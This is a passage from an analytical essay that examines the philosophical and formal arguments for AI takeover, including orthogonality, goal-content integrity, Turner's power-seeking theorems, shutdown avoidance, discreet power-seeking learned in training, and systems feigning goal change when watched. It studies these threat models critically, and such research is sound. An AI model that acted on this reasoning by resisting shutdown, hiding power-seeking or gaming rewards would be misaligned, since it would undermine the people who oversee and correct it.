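The conflict test is the most important of the four because it fits Weber's idea of power as carrying out one's will despite resistance. It is also the hardest to apply in advance. If an agent gives way over the choice of a bearings supplier, that is weak evidence about what it would do if the company tried to shut it down. The AI systems Karnofsky describes, which behave well while they wait for a good opportunity, would also give way in every small conflict like this one.

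Gradual disempowerment is easy to miss for a different reason. Each company's AI serves the company's goals and gives way whenever managers overrule it, so people appear to be in control on both the goals test and the conflict test. Only the stopping test reveals the problem, and only if someone asks what a company would lose by withdrawing its AI while its competitors kept theirs.

### Power and responsibility

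Deciding who has power doesn't decide who is responsible. If a dog slips its lead and bites someone, it acted on its own, but its owner may still have to pay. Similarly, if the agent buys steel against the company's instructions, the company could still owe the steelmaker, because it put the agent in a position to place orders in its name. The agent has no money to pay compensation, and it can't apologize in a way that commits it to anything.

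Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues discuss what scholars call a "responsibility gap", in which a system makes consequential choices and nobody fully answers for them. Companies once posed a similar difficulty because, in a remark usually credited to the British judge Edward Thurlow, they have neither bodies to punish nor souls to condemn. The law dealt with this by making companies liable out of their own assets, which would work for an AI agent only if someone gave it assets to lose.

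People can also be responsible for things they have little power over. A manager who signs off 4,000 contracts that she can't check is formally answerable for them, but she has about as little influence over them as the clerk who approved the whole payment queue without reading it had over the payments. Naming her as the responsible person would reassure an auditor without giving the company back any control. Making the company pay for the agent's mistakes might do more good, if it led the board to keep a few human buyers while they were still cheap to keep.

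## Whether the argument uses intelligence in two senses

Some critics think the argument for AI takeover equivocates on "intelligence", meaning that it uses the word in different senses. Equivocation can make an argument invalid, so that its conclusion can be false even if its premises are true. For example, "Banks lend money, and the Thames has two banks, so the Thames has two things that lend money" has true premises but a false conclusion, because "bank" means a business in the first premise and a strip of land in the second.

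### Two premises and two senses

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the standard argument to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control. (They call this the singularity claim.)
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals. (This is the orthogonality thesis.)
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

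They accept both premises, but only by reading "intelligence" differently in each. Premise 1 requires *general intelligence*, the human kind but more of it. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect far better than people in "virtually all domains of interest", and it's easy to believe that people would struggle to control one. Premise 2 requires *instrumental intelligence*, skill at finding the means to a given goal. That skill can serve any goal, even counting grains of sand, because it doesn't include asking whether the goal is worth pursuing. Definitions of intelligence as success at reaching goals describe this instrumental kind.

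One objection is that premise 2 covers both kinds of intelligence, because general intelligence presumably includes instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon answer that the orthogonality thesis would then hold only for the instrumental part, and that the rest might still lead the system to question its goals.

An earlier critic made a similar charge in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 post on the EA Forum. He finds three senses of the word in Bostrom's book and rates how plausible each outcome in Bostrom's argument would be under each sense:

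| Sense of "intelligence" | Rapid self-improvement | All six superpowers | Absurd goals | Goals that never change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability at most human mental tasks | Very unlikely | Very likely | Very unlikely | Unlikely |
| A single quantity, like IQ | Likely | Very unlikely | Unclear | Unclear |
| Skill at prediction and planning | Unclear | Very unlikely | Likely | Likely |

No row has every outcome rated as likely. But the ratings are the critic's own judgement, and a reader of the post disputes some of them. The reader argues that an AI could improve several abilities at once, so rapid self-improvement doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. The reader adds that some people with a deep grasp of literature and moral philosophy have still wanted terrible things.

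### Trying one sense for both premises

Müller and Cannon try to repair the argument by using "intelligence" in the same sense throughout. They doubt premise 2 if both premises are about general intelligence. Someone raised to count grains of sand could come to wonder why they do it, and stop. A defender of the premise would have to say that intelligent agents can't reflect on their goals, can but don't, reflect but never revise them, or revise them but don't act on the result. People sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly, so all four answers conflict with what we know of humans, the only general intelligence we can observe.

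If both premises are instead about instrumental intelligence, the problem is in premise 1. AlphaGo is already superintelligent at finding winning moves, but it models only the board and threatens nobody. A dangerous version would have to take account of things outside the game. Stephen Omohundro, an early writer on AI motivation, described a chess computer that works out that more computing power or a secure electricity supply would help it win. Müller and Cannon call this a change of *frame*, meaning a change in what the system treats as relevant to its problem. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. In their view, changing frames is a mark of general intelligence, so the supposedly instrumental system in such stories is actually a general one.

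They illustrate this with an imaginary "AlphaGo+++". The takeover argument seems to require that this system could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" and plan to rob a bank to bribe its opponent, but could not think "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". They see no reason why a system that can realize the first thought is relevant could not realize the same about the second.

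Müller and Cannon also consider adding an assumption, such as relativism, the view that no goal is better than any other and so reflection cannot reveal a better one. This would rescue premise 2, but then anyone who called human extinction a risk would mean only that it was bad by their own standards. Müller and Cannon object that the people who warn of existential risk have neither stated this assumption nor defended it.

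The other candidate assumption is that an AI might know what is right without being moved to do it. They doubt whether moral insight can come without moral motivation, and whether an AI without motivation would be dangerous. They add that the argument would then no longer need the orthogonality thesis. These are weak grounds for rejecting the assumption, because an AI that lacks *moral* motivation can still be strongly motivated to win at Go, and needing one fewer premise doesn't make an argument worse.

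Müller and Cannon conclude that there is not yet a sound argument for existential risk from AI. They acknowledge that they may have missed one, and that highly capable instrumental AI could do significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

### Reflecting on a goal and keeping it

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence. He can't think of any aspect of intelligence that would not serve some goal, and he counts reasoning about ethics as another skill an agent can use for its own purposes.

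He accepts that a superintelligent AI could reflect on its goals, since otherwise it would be worse than people at something important. He also accepts that it would act on whatever goals it ended up with, because he uses "goals" to mean what an AI acts to achieve. He is unsure whether it *would* reflect on its final goals, the ones it pursues for their own sake, and thinks the answer may depend on how its developers build it. But he gives a detailed reason to think that it would rarely revise them.

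Suppose an AI has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and something prompts it to consider preserving ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals at that point is the number of paperclips, so it works out which choice would produce more. If it expects a billion paperclips from keeping its goal and a thousand from switching, competent reflection will lead it to keep its goal.

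The resulting reluctance to change is called goal-content integrity, and Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, counts it among the means that serve a wide range of final goals. Häggström gives an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless a paperclip maker adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. In return, the more powerful AI will maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. The paperclip maker agrees because that gives it more paperclips. Bostrom's paper has a less exotic exception, in which an agent takes on the final goal of honouring its commitments so that others can trust it enough to make deals. In both cases the agent changes its goal because doing so serves the old one, so these exceptions do not show that an AI would reason its way to better values.

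Häggström also finds an ambiguity in asking which thoughts AlphaGo+++ could have. It could certainly *consider* whether killing everyone has negative utility, since people can, but it might not *conclude* that it does. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because that claim is false. If "negative utility" means winning fewer games of Go, it may also be false that killing everyone has negative utility.

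This answers the complaint that the line between the two sets of thoughts is arbitrary. Being turned off and bribery both affect the system's chances of winning, but whether a win is honourable does not. A commenter in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a discussion Cannon started by posting the paper on the forum LessWrong, gives an example of how a person might come to think the same way. In it, everyone you love is in a secret prison and you are in a simulation full of unconscious characters. If white wins a certain game of Go, everyone goes free, and if black wins, everyone will be tortured forever. You would bribe your opponent without hesitation, and a lecture on honourable play wouldn't sway you, though you'd understand it.

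The evidence from people also supports Müller and Cannon less than they suggest. Another commenter there observes that Andrew Wiles pursued a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and Hitler pursued the destruction of peoples he thought inferior. Both had general intelligence, and both kept to their very different goals for years.

### Whether knowing what is right would be enough

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the paperclip maker couldn't rise above its narrow view and switch to a worthier goal. Häggström answered that an AI that did so had never really had paperclips as its final goal, and that its goal must have been to make paperclips until something better came along. He admits that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible.

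They might not be possible if three contested claims about ethics were all true:

- There are objective moral truths.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them.
- Any such agent that knows them will act on them.

Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and says that if it holds, the paperclip maker can be expected to give up its goal. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, a post on the EA Forum, defends roughly this view. It argues that a mind millions of times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. The author finds the objections strong enough to put the probability that the orthogonality thesis is true near 50 percent.

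The philosopher Leonard Dung explains a problem with the third claim in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* The claim resembles moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has some motivation to do it. In a 2020 survey that he cites, about 65 percent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 percent towards internalism. But internalism is a view about what counts as a moral judgement. A strict internalist can accept that a professor might write excellent papers on ethics and feel no inclination to behave well, but would deny that she is sincerely making moral judgements. The same applies to an AI that says killing is wrong and then kills everyone, which Dung calls "not comforting".

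Even an AI that acted on objective morality might harm humans. Häggström notes that if morality required maximizing pleasure, an AI might have strong moral reasons to turn all available matter, including human brains, into whatever produced pleasure most efficiently.

In a further defence, Bostrom limits the orthogonality thesis to skill at prediction, planning and finding means. He says the thesis could hold even if moral facts motivated everyone who fully understood them, because an AI might lack the faculty needed to understand them. But such an AI would not exceed people in *virtually all* domains, as his definition of superintelligence requires, so premise 1 could no longer rely on that definition. Müller and Cannon complained of this mismatch.

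The argument can avoid using intelligence in two senses by weakening premise 1. Dung thinks an AI could plausibly overpower humanity by being better than people in some strategically important domains, without being superintelligent. Carlsmith takes this approach by listing tasks that confer power, such as persuasion and strategy. To excel at these tasks, an AI needs to understand how people think about ethics well enough to predict and persuade them, but it need not share their conclusions.

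### What the exchange leaves open

The takeover argument can therefore be valid with a single sense of "intelligence", or without the word. In the LessWrong discussion, Müller and Cannon offer a version that is plainly valid. Its first premise is that if there is a realistic prospect of a superintelligent AI that is both out of control and able to have any goals, there is an existential risk. Its second premise is that there is such a prospect, and it follows that there is an existential risk. Müller and Cannon doubt that one system could meet both conditions, but Häggström gives good reason to think that it could.

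But he argues only that the probability of catastrophe stays above zero as long as the Tall Order might be false. His own estimate, close to 10 percent over the next hundred years, rests on other arguments. Orthogonality alone can't justify such a figure. According to *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, another EA Forum post, one well-known defence of the thesis was probably meant to show that few pairings of high intelligence and motivation are impossible. Readers can easily take this to mean that all pairings are about equally likely, which is a far stronger claim.

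The likelihood that an AI will have bad goals depends on how developers train it. Dung observes that in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a numerical reward, developers can train a system to excel at almost any reward function. For example, some game-playing systems have learned to go round in circles collecting points. This suggests that ability and goals are separate in current methods. Dung leaves open whether such varied rewards could produce a system that handles a wide range of complex tasks in the real world.

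Two recent critics think the danger is smaller than this suggests. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) holds that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden", because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. Even if this applied to AI, values that grew out of an AI's need to survive might give it more reason to resist people. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that many examples of systems learning the wrong goal involve very simple systems, such as one that collects keys and ignores the chests they open. Any current language model can explain why that would be a mistake. This weakens the fear that a highly intelligent system would misunderstand its instructions, but it doesn't show that the system would care about them, which is the distinction Dung draws.

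Müller and Cannon also keep one good point from the LessWrong discussion, which is that people who picture AI as an instrumental reasoner should explain how that picture fits the machines developers are actually building. Häggström's paperclip maker protects its goal because it has a single, fixed one. A system with conflicting goals, or no lasting goal, might drift. But it need not drift towards human values, and one commenter argues that drift would make an AI more dangerous, because even perfect knowledge of its current goal would not assure anyone that it was safe.

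### From a high score to danger

A different slip moves from capability on a test to danger in the world.

- **Faulty version:** The model outscores nearly every human expert on a difficult benchmark. Therefore, it is dangerous.
- **Repaired version:** The model outscores nearly every human expert on a difficult benchmark. *A model with that score can do a particular harmful task outside the test, and it, or someone using it, will have the means and a reason to do so.* Therefore, it is dangerous.

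AlphaGo shows why the faulty version fails. It beats every human expert at Go, a very hard game, yet it is harmless. The extra premise is false for AlphaGo because playing Go, however well, doesn't injure anyone.

The same premise can be quite plausible for other tests. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends tracking particular high-stakes capabilities, especially sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research, instead of asking whether AI has reached artificial general intelligence. One reason is that AI abilities are uneven. Models in 2024 could solve complex physics problems but could not reliably count the letter "r" in "strawberry", so an impressive score in one field is weak evidence of ability in another.

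The extra premise also has to assume more for some tests than for others. A test of hacking can use copies of the software that real companies run, so success is fairly direct evidence of what a model could do if it were connected to those companies' systems. A written virology exam is less direct evidence of danger, because even a perfect mark doesn't show that anyone who wanted to spread a disease would have the laboratory, the materials and enough practical skill to use the answers.

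### From any person to all people together

The other slip compares an AI with individuals and draws a conclusion about everyone at once.

- **Faulty version:** The AI is more intelligent than any person. Therefore, it is more powerful than all people together.
- **Repaired version:** The AI is more intelligent than any person. *Its lead is large enough, and it can obtain enough resources and access, to outmatch everything that people can bring to bear together, including their tools, organizations and other AI.* Therefore, it is more powerful than all people together.

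The faulty version moves from intelligence to power, and from any one person to all people combined. For example, the strongest woman in a village can beat each of her neighbours at tug-of-war and still lose to ten of them pulling together.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, records four speakers who argue that an AI far more intelligent than people could model, predict and exploit them, so humans could not control or contest it. But being able to exploit each person doesn't by itself mean being able to defeat institutions designed to withstand any one person's mistake. For example, a bank that requires two signatures is harder to cheat than either signer.

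Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, examines one way to support the extra premise. On his reading, Bostrom claims that a system with *sufficient* intelligence relative to all others, governments included, would determine the fate of the world. An intelligence explosion is meant to provide that lead. Bostrom's model of it is

dI/dt = O / R

where dI/dt is the rate at which intelligence grows, O is the effort going into improving it, and R is "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. Benthall points out that recalcitrance may rise too, as the system uses up the easy improvements. Suppose effort equals the system's intelligence. With recalcitrance fixed at 1, a system at level 100 improves by 100 units a year. If recalcitrance has also risen to 100, it improves by only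 1. Steady growth of that kind could still take it past everyone eventually, but opponents would have much longer to respond.

Benthall then considers prediction, which many other abilities depend on. A system can improve its calculations only up to a limit, its speed depends on its hardware, and it has to get new data from the world. A large lead in intelligence may therefore itself require resources, which other people may control. Benthall doesn't claim that these constraints rule out an intelligence explosion.

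Critics of the takeover argument often rely on that dependence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) replies that they underestimate a superintelligence, which could manipulate economic systems or gain access by hacking. That could be true, but it mostly restates the extra premise rather than supporting it, because the success of hacking also depends on the defenders. Critics also shouldn't assume that all people would act together. An AI would only have to defeat those who opposed it, and some people might never notice or might take its side.

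### An argument with fixed terms

Most of the dispute over meaning disappears if the argument names abilities, goals and opponents directly:

1. Developers will build AI systems that outperform people at stated tasks, such as hacking, persuasion and strategy, under real conditions.
2. Some of these systems will have final goals that their developers did not intend, and reflection will not lead them to goals that are safe for people.
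3. Those systems will seek power over people as a means to their goals.
4. With the access that people give them and whatever they can take, they will defeat the people and AI systems that oppose them, and nobody will be able to reverse this.
5. Therefore, AI systems will take control from humanity permanently.

The word "intelligence" doesn't appear in the argument. Anyone who wants a weaker conclusion, such as a 10 percent chance of takeover, can assign probabilities to its four premises, as Carlsmith did with his.

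Developers can test premise 1 task by task. Müller and Cannon disagree with Häggström about premise 2, and an experiment could provide evidence about it. Researchers could train a series of increasingly capable systems to pursue the same odd goal, ask each to examine whether the goal was worthwhile, and then observe what it did when given a free choice. The results would favour Müller and Cannon if the more capable systems tended to drop the goal for something more humane, and Häggström if they kept pursuing it even as they wrote better essays on ethics. The researchers would have to judge each system by what it did when it had no sign of being watched, since a system might protect its goal by claiming to have abandoned it.

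Premise 3 needs evidence that systems with such goals seek power even when they could pursue those goals in other ways. The useful evidence for premise 4 would come from contests between a more able side and a side with more money, people or weapons.

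## What theorems about power show and what takeover still requires

The third premise in that list, that AI systems with unintended goals will seek power over people, is the one that researchers have tried to support with mathematics. The best-known attempt is *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021). How far its result supports the takeover argument depends heavily on what the paper means by "power" and "tend".

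### Power as a range of options

Turner and colleagues study an agent in a Markov decision process, a simplified world with a finite number of states. At each step the agent takes an action, which moves it to another state or leaves it where it is. A reward function gives each state a number for how good it is by the standard of the agent's goal. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if the agent collects as much reward as possible by following it.

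They define the POWER of a state, which they write in capitals, as how well an agent could do from there, on average, if someone picked its goal at random:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

- s is the state the agent is in, and R(s) is the reward for being there.
- γ (gamma) is the discount rate, between 0 and 1. At 0.9, a reward one step later counts for 90 percent as much.
- V*(s, γ) is the most discounted reward that the agent could collect from s onwards.
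- E is the average over a distribution of reward functions.

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change where it already is. The factor in front turns a total into an average per step, so an agent that will get a reward of 0.6 at every future step has a POWER of 0.6.

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left branch leads to one end state, and the right branch leads to a junction where the agent can choose among three others. Once the agent enters an end state, it stays there and collects that state's reward at every step. Only end states carry rewards, and each one's reward is a fixed number chosen at random between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.

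The left branch has only one end state, whose reward is 0.5 on average. On the right, the agent can choose the best of three end states. Three random points divide the line from 0 to 1 into four gaps of equal average length, so the highest reward there is 0.75 on average. The left branch therefore has a POWER of 0.5 and the right branch 0.75. The highest of all four rewards is equally likely to be in any end state, and three of the four are on the right, so going right is optimal in three quarters of the draws.

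POWER includes how well the agent could have done at other goals, which optimization power leaves out. The AI with the Dyson sphere would have very high POWER, even though its optimization power is less than 1 bit. The LessWrong post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* explains the definition and links it to the everyday idea of power as the ability to achieve goals in general, which money increases.

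The definition assumes that the agent acts perfectly, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this can give odd results. It seems wrong, for example, to say that you have the power to win the lottery just because some ticket will win. They therefore add a version of POWER that depends on what the agent knows how to do. In their example, a world has five end states, two of which are extremely hard to find. If the rewards are uniform, as at the fork, an agent that acts at random averages 0.5, one that can find three of the end states averages 0.75, and one that can find all five averages about 0.83. Only the agent's understanding has changed, so in this model greater intelligence does bring greater power to achieve things. But the available end states limit that power. In a world with only one end state, every agent averages 0.5, regardless of its intelligence.

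### What "most" goals favour

Nobody knows that an AI system's rewards would be uniformly distributed, so Turner and colleagues look for a result that holds for other distributions too, by shuffling rewards among states. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards, such as 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, to the four end states at the fork, and the largest reward falls on the right in 18 of them. More generally, they prove that if one part of a world contains a copy of everything in another part, under some relabelling of the states, then at least as many arrangements favour the larger part as favour the smaller.

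Relatively few reward functions favour shutdown, because an agent that is off stays in one state for ever. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, replacing the usual score with arbitrary rewards. At one point, going left kills the player and leads only to a "game over" screen, while going elsewhere keeps thousands of other long-run outcomes within reach. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward would therefore avoid going left under most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the real score.

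The move that gives an agent more POWER isn't always the better one. In another of their examples, one move leads to a state with a POWER of 0.75 and the other to a state with 0.67, yet the second is optimal in two-thirds of the draws. A traveller might face a similar choice between a main station that serves three towns and a local stop with quicker trains to two of them. The main station leaves more options open, but it is slower for anyone going to either of those two.

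Turner and colleagues prove these results for optimal agents in finite worlds whose state the agent can fully observe. They point out that many real tasks don't meet these conditions and that trained systems are rarely optimal. They expect the main conclusions to generalize, but say they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power. They also note that counting every arrangement equally ignores developers' efforts to specify good rewards.

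The agent at the fork is also alone. POWER measures its range of options, and an agent can have many options without controlling anyone. A castaway on a large island can fish, farm or build a boat, but she has power over nobody. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that an optimal agent with a very long time horizon will tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They write that they do not yet formally understand if, when or why seeking POWER disempowers others.

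### From useful power to catastrophic power

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that discussions of instrumental convergence tend to run three claims together:

- **Goal Realization:** certain things, such as power, would increase the chances of achieving a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
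- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Goal Realization doesn't imply Goal Pursuit, because agents usually have several goals. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Goal Pursuit also doesn't establish how much power an agent would seek. Most people want a salary, few would rob a bank, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people find the prospect unappealing, not only because they expect to fail.

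In a larger version of the fork, a small reluctance to break a rule can change which branch is usually optimal. Suppose the left branch has 100 end states and the right branch has 1,000. Going right is optimal in 10 draws out of 11, but the POWER of the two branches is almost the same, at about 0.990 and 0.999. If going right also reduces the agent's reward by 0.05, perhaps because it involves breaking a rule, then going left becomes optimal in more than 99 percent of the draws. So more power can be better for a large majority of goals, yet much better for almost none of them. This depends on rewards having a ceiling. An agent that wants as much money as possible could gain far more from the larger branch.

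Defenders of the takeover argument often support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit informally, by saying that developers will deploy misaligned systems and that such systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but no threat to anyone. A dangerous one would have to care far too little about humanity losing control, or value something else so much that getting enough of it would outweigh that loss.

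Some AI systems have exploited badly chosen rewards. Researchers rewarded one agent for minimizing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to test its drugs. Thorstad put this plan to the language model GPT-4o, which rejected it and gave the right moral reasons. He concludes that systems with a broad understanding of morality are much less likely to take a careless instruction literally, though understanding why a plan is wrong doesn't guarantee that a system would refuse to carry it out.

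Thorstad then raises three objections to using Turner and colleagues' theorems to support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The first is that results about avoiding shutdown help to explain why people couldn't stop an AI that was already trying to disempower humanity, but not why it was trying. Seeking POWER doesn't explain this either, since an agent that wanted to save the whales would also seek the best position from which to do so.

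His second objection is that the results depend on how the modeller divides the world into states. Thorstad imagines adding a "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If four kinds of sheep-counting replaced the single end state on the left of the original fork, four of the seven end states would be there, and most arrangements would favour going left. If this changed what AI systems did, developers could make them harmless by adding enough kinds of sheep-counting. More plausibly, a sophisticated agent would regard them all as much the same. But then the number of states in a model is a poor guide to what an agent will prefer, and the fact that shutdown is only one state does little to show that an agent would avoid it.

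Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. He assigns a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the road and −100 to robbing her. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the possible actions would greatly increase the number of shuffles that favour crime. But he would be no more likely to attack her, because his upbringing didn't give him random values. Training doesn't give an AI random goals either, so this is the most damaging of the three objections. The theorems therefore need a supporting account of which goals training tends to produce.

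### What defenders can reply

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, extend the theory to trained agents. They assume that an agent has learned one of the goals consistent with the rewards it received in training. They then prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation where it has that option. Training narrows the range of possible goals, but the remaining goals may assign the same rewards in every situation the agent has met and different rewards in new ones. This partly answers Thorstad, although the claim that the agent is "likely" to avoid shutdown still depends on an assumption about which of the remaining goals training tends to produce. Developers might also include shutdown in training, so that it would no longer be a new situation.

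Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that this could backfire, because seeking power often leads to useful results, which earn rewards. Penalizing it whenever someone notices could therefore inadvertently teach a system to seek power discreetly or where nobody is looking closely. If so, good behaviour in training would be less reassuring than Thorstad's comparison with an upbringing suggests. Finding out how often this happens requires studying actual systems.

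*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives the most careful general defence, answering Thorstad's earlier work and similar criticism from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. Tarsney drops the assumption that an agent adds up rewards over time and lets it rank final outcomes in any way. He represents ignorance about its goals by choosing them at random, without favouring any outcome in advance or ruling out any goal. He still assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, meaning that it weighs the value of each possible outcome by its probability. He finds that power, in several senses, is a convergent instrumental goal to differing degrees.

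Tarsney also proves that no notion of power that makes it a convergent goal can rank every pair of options. For example, a billion dollars and command of an army both open up many possibilities, but which is more useful may depend on what their owner wants. In such cases, knowing that power is generally useful doesn't tell us what an agent will choose.

Tarsney thinks the prediction is more informative for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Suppose an agent values its best possible outcome at 1 and its worst at 0, and an attempt to gain absolute power has a 90 percent chance of success. If success lets it bring about its best outcome and failure leads to its worst, the attempt has an expected value of 0.9. Almost any agent that expects less than 0.9 from continuing its work would therefore try. With a 10 percent chance of success, the expected value is only 0.1,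 and many agents would do better not to try.

This is the best reply to Thorstad, because it explains how an ordinary goal could lead an agent to an extreme grab for power without wanting power for its own sake. But it doesn't apply to an agent that cares enough about people staying in control, because a takeover would rule out that agent's best outcome. The reply also implies that an agent's motive to take over depends on its chances of success. Someone who doubts that AI systems could win against organized human opposition therefore has a reason to doubt that they would try, provided that the systems judge their chances correctly.

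Defenders can also say that they don't need a claim as strong as Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which concerns a wide range of agents. Carlsmith's argument requires only that *some* deployed systems seek power on a large scale. In Tarsney's account of the argument, the danger is that developers can't be extremely confident, before releasing a system, that they have trained out a default tendency to seek power. He doesn't endorse the whole argument, and he thinks it is unclear whether such tendencies will be hard to remove. But if a few unusual systems are enough, defenders can no longer rely mainly on instrumental convergence, and they need evidence about the goals of the particular systems that companies deploy.

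### Three ways for people to lose power

Even if AI systems sought and gained power, people might keep theirs. Bales assumes for the sake of argument that the systems will acquire a great deal of power and will not care about human flourishing. He then asks whether each of his three forms of disempowerment would follow.

| Form | What people lose | How AI systems could gain power without causing it |
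|---|---|---|
| Domination | Freedom from illegitimate power over them | The systems get what they want from people by trade |
| Incapacitation | The ability to build decent lives | They employ people on good terms and keep them away from only a few dangerous technologies |
| Disenfranchisement | A say in the course of civilization | Their goals are too narrow to give them a reason to steer it |

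Some philosophers hold that being *able* to control others without regard for their interests is enough to dominate them, as a master dominates a slave whom he happens to treat kindly. Bales accepts that sufficiently powerful AI systems would probably dominate people in this sense whether or not they used their power, although some systems might build institutions that could prevent this by restraining the others. He therefore concentrates on whether they would use such power.

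His two reasons why they might, that human labour is useful and that humans might interfere, apply only within what he calls a "Goldilocks zone". An AI that is too weak can't gain power over people, while one that is strong enough may have little use for their work and little to fear from them. Systems might pass through the zone as they improve. The zone might also not exist, if any AI able to control people would already be so strong that it didn't need to.

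Within the zone, force would also have to work better than trade. Even the winner of a war loses resources, and an AI that attacked people would face retaliation, perhaps from other AI systems on their side. It might gain more by hiring people than by conquering them. Bales adds that economic dependence can itself be a form of control, as critics of international lenders have long argued. Peaceful trade would not guarantee that people kept their power, but it complicates the argument that they would lose it.

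The more worrying route is through resources, and it doesn't require a Goldilocks zone. An AI with a goal that is never complete, such as making ever more money, might keep taking land, energy and materials until people had too little left to live on. It would not need to control them, fear them or want anything from them. An AI with modest goals would probably need little, and people may hardly notice what it takes. Even an AI with vast ambitions might leave people enough of the Earth to live well if they had weapons that could survive a first strike and deter an attack.

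This fits well with Tarsney's result that systems close to absolute power would have the most predictable reason to seek the rest of it. By then, they might have no use for human workers. The danger to people would then come mainly from the resources the systems took for other purposes, and how much they took would depend on the scope of their goals. Bales concludes that the case for human disempowerment is fairly strong if Yudkowsky and Bostrom are right about how capable and ambitious AI systems will be. But he considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative, and he guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably.

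### A formula for effective power

POWER describes an imaginary agent, and Bales's categories describe what people might lose. Neither is a way to assess how much power a particular AI system has in its actual circumstances. Sienicki and Sienicki try to list what that depends on:

P = F(c, a, r, d, k; η)

- P is the system's effective power.
- c stands for its relevant cognitive abilities, such as reasoning and planning.
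- a is its autonomy, which depends on the surrounding software as well as the model.
- r is its access to resources.
- d is the authority that someone has delegated to it.
- k is its coordination with, and connections to, people and other systems.
- η (eta) is its surroundings, including institutions and controls.
- F stands for whatever relationship connects these factors to effective power.

The formula helps keep the terms apart. Between the manufacturing company's first deployment and its third, a, r and d all rose while c stayed the same, so anyone who tracked only c would have missed the change. Because r and d are separate, a password that a model was never meant to use also counts towards its power, even if it isn't on the model's list of permissions.

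But nobody can use the formula to calculate anything. Sienicki and Sienicki state that it is uncalibrated and that they have not specified F, and most of the dispute about intelligence and power is over the form of F. Suppose a brilliant model on an isolated computer scores 10 for cognition and 0 for everything else. Its power is 10 if F adds the scores and 0 if F multiplies them. The formula allows either, but someone who expects the model to persuade someone to release it would reject multiplication, and someone who thinks that power comes from institutions would reject addition.

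The formula also describes a single moment, while the takeover argument is about change over time. An intelligent system might use c to increase r, by earning money, and then use r to gain more autonomy or authority. Sienicki and Sienicki recognize that access can grow in this way, but the formula can't show how quickly it would grow or what would stop it. And because η covers the whole environment, including everyone who might resist, the formula can be made to fit almost any result. If a very capable system achieved little, one could always say that η was unfavourable.

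A higher value for one factor also doesn't necessarily mean more power or more danger. Better coordination could help AI systems work against people, or help people supervise AI systems. Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish effective power from harm, and harm from permanent loss of control, each of which needs its own explanation. Researchers could begin to work out F by changing one factor at a time, for instance by giving the same model different budgets or different models the same budget, and recording what each achieves against opponents trying to stop it.

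### The premises still needed

An argument that starts from the usefulness of power and ends with takeover has to add the following premises:

1. Some AI systems will pursue goals over time, and do so well enough for results about ideal agents to be a reasonable guide to their behaviour.
2. Training will leave some of these systems with goals that are hard to satisfy and that place too little weight on people staying in control.
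3. Those systems will expect to achieve more by seeking great power than by working within the limits people set.
4. The power they seek will come at people's expense, because force works better than trade or because they take what people need.
5. They will gain enough resources, access and authority to defeat the people and AI systems that resist them.
6. People will be unable to reverse the result.

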